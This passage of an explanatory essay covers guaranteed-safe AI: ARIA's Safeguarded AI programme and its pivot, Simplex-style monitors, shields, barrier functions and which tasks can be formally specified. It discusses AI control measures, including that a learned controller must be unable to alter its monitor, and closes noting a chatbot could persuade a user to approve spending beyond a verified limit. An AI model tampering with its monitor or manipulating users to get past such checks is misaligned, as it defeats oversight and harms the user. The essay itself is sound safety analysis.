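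Some supporters hope to get a partial guarantee by modelling whether a virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. Such a test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback they accept. It would also approve a virus that harms only crops, unless the specification covered crops too.

Other disagreements are about aims. Supporters concede that their approach does not suit chatbots. They want to use it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that science describes well. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but does not think they can replace work on making general AI systems safe. People will still use machine learning where it works better, and a simple loop can turn a system that recommends actions into one that takes them. Experiments can show whether verified tools are good enough to compete, but not whether protecting infrastructure is the right goal for people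 who mainly fear general-purpose AI.

It makes sense to add monitors and backup systems to an AI system that has a proof, because a monitor can detect when an assumption of the proof has become false. Critics also find it odd to add them to something already "guaranteed", which is a fair objection to the name. Like "formally verified", it suggests more than a conditional theorem can establish.

### ARIA's programme

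The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple launched based on these ideas. ARIA originally planned to show that people can use AI under quantitative guarantees in safety-critical work, in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. In April 2025, ARIA funded nine teams to work on such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

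Power grids show why people want the guarantees. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the yearly cost of balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid at more than £3 billion. Learned controllers could help by coordinating large numbers of small devices, but the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, which describes an ARIA project, explains that grid operators have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees.

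The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continues. Ammann, the new director, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Timely agreement now seems less likely.

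The programme now focuses on verification tools and cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight new projects. According to ARIA (2026), proofs about software would close off only some routes of attack, but defenders could then concentrate on the others.

In June 2026 ARIA still wrote that success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper works in a safety-critical field. In early December the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reported no such demonstration. It described a project on medicine supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes involved and begun working with companies on applications.

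The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's reasons for changing it do not include a failure of the method. But with the change, ARIA gave up the larger trials that would have provided the best evidence about world models of physical systems. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood prolonged attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. That is good evidence for verified software, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate world model for a powerful AI system.

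### Proving the software around the model

Engineers can also leave the learned model unproved and verify the ordinary software that limits what it can do. They still need a world model, but it can be much simpler if the software only has to enforce a few limits.

In the *Simplex* design, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that the system is near a limit. Deciding when to switch is the difficult part, because the simple controller must still have time to make the system safe. The reactor protection system that Littlewood and Rushby analysed also used a simple channel to back up a complex one.

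Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves two metres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over once an obstacle is less than 42 metres ahead, or slightly earlier if the learned controller might be accelerating.

The car will then stop in time even if the learned controller does the worst possible thing, provided that the brakes, the road and the measured distance are as assumed. On a wet road that halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so the same monitor brakes about 40 metres too late. The measured distance is a bigger problem, because a monitor that relies on the learned model to detect pedestrians won't brake for one the model has missed. Dalrymple and colleagues rightly note that people can specify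 safety for a whole car even though nobody can specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. But the proof then needs an assumption about how well the sensors work.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the car gets anywhere, because a bad enough learned controller will make it keep stopping. Some systems have no safe state to stop in. An insulin pump can safely stop for a few hours but not for days, and switching off a power grid's controller may cause a blackout. The learned controller must also be unable to alter the monitor. A kernel like seL4 can ensure this if engineers configure it correctly.

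A *shield* checks every action and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of the specification. The inequality for the insulin pump is a simple shield. In general, engineers calculate a shield by listing all the states that satisfy the specification, then removing every state from which no action is certain to lead to a state on the list. They repeat the removal until no such states are left. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

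For example, suppose a battery must always meet a building's demand of at most two units of energy an hour, and the controller can buy up to two units an hour. Every charge level is then safe, and the shield needs to intervene only when fewer than two units are left. If demand can reach three units every hour, the battery may lose one unit an hour even if the controller buys as much as it can. The calculation then removes the empty battery from the set of safe states, then the battery with one unit, and so on until no states remain. No controller, learned or not, can guarantee that the battery will always meet this demand.

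A shield keeps the system within the specification even if the learned model chooses its actions at random, as long as the world model is right. But the permitted actions aren't necessarily good ones. For example, a shielded battery controller may never let the battery run out, yet still buy all its electricity at the highest price.

Finally, the learned model can supply a proof along with its answer. Programs suit this method well, and Anthropic and others have shown that AI can now write such proofs on a large scale. For a physical system, the proof may consist of a single function B, called a *barrier function*, with three properties:

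- B(x) ≤ 0 in the starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that the world model allows next.

By induction, B is never positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a braking car, B can be the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle. As the car slows down, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B doesn't rise.

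A suitable function may be very hard to find, but Ammann expects AI to search for one and a small, trusted program to check it. If the learned model proposes a wrong function, the checker rejects it and the system does not act on it. But the model is not guaranteed to find a correct one in time. If the function is itself a neural network, the checker also has to prove a property of that network for every relevant state, which is practical only for fairly small networks.

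### Which tasks have a clear boundary?

All these methods need a specification, and tasks differ greatly in how much of what people want they can write down:

| Task | What people can specify | What they have to assume or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Both versions behave the same way | The original did what people wanted |
| Making DNA from an approved list | Every sequence is on the list | The listed sequences are harmless |
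| Giving insulin | Glucose stays within limits | How the user's body responds |
| Driving | Speeds, distances and rules of the road | The sensors detect everyone, and other drivers stay within the modelled behaviour |
| Diagnosing disease | Some rules, such as never recommending a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy | The diagnosis is right |
| Giving advice or persuading people | Very little | The effect on the listener is good |

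Translating a program is about as clear a task as compiling one, because the original program and its translation are both formal. Software tasks in general are less clear. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, points out that many developers write programs that depend on other organisations' systems, whose code they can't see.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis system whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. This describes the goal, but a verifier would need a formal definition of which diagnosis is right for each patient. If doctors had that definition, they would have little need for a learned model.

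They are more cautious about chatbots. Whether advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the listener's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

Cautious limits might solve this problem for a pump, but they don't for a chatbot. If the world model allows the user to do anything after reading an answer, no answer is provably harmless, and only a chatbot that never answers can be proved safe. If the model allows less, somebody has to justify a limit on what people will do after a conversation, and no science provides such a limit.

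Engineers can still prove things about what a chatbot is able to do besides talk. For example, they could verify that it can't spend more than £50 without the user's confirmation. The proof would hold however the chatbot behaved, but the chatbot could persuade the user to confirm.
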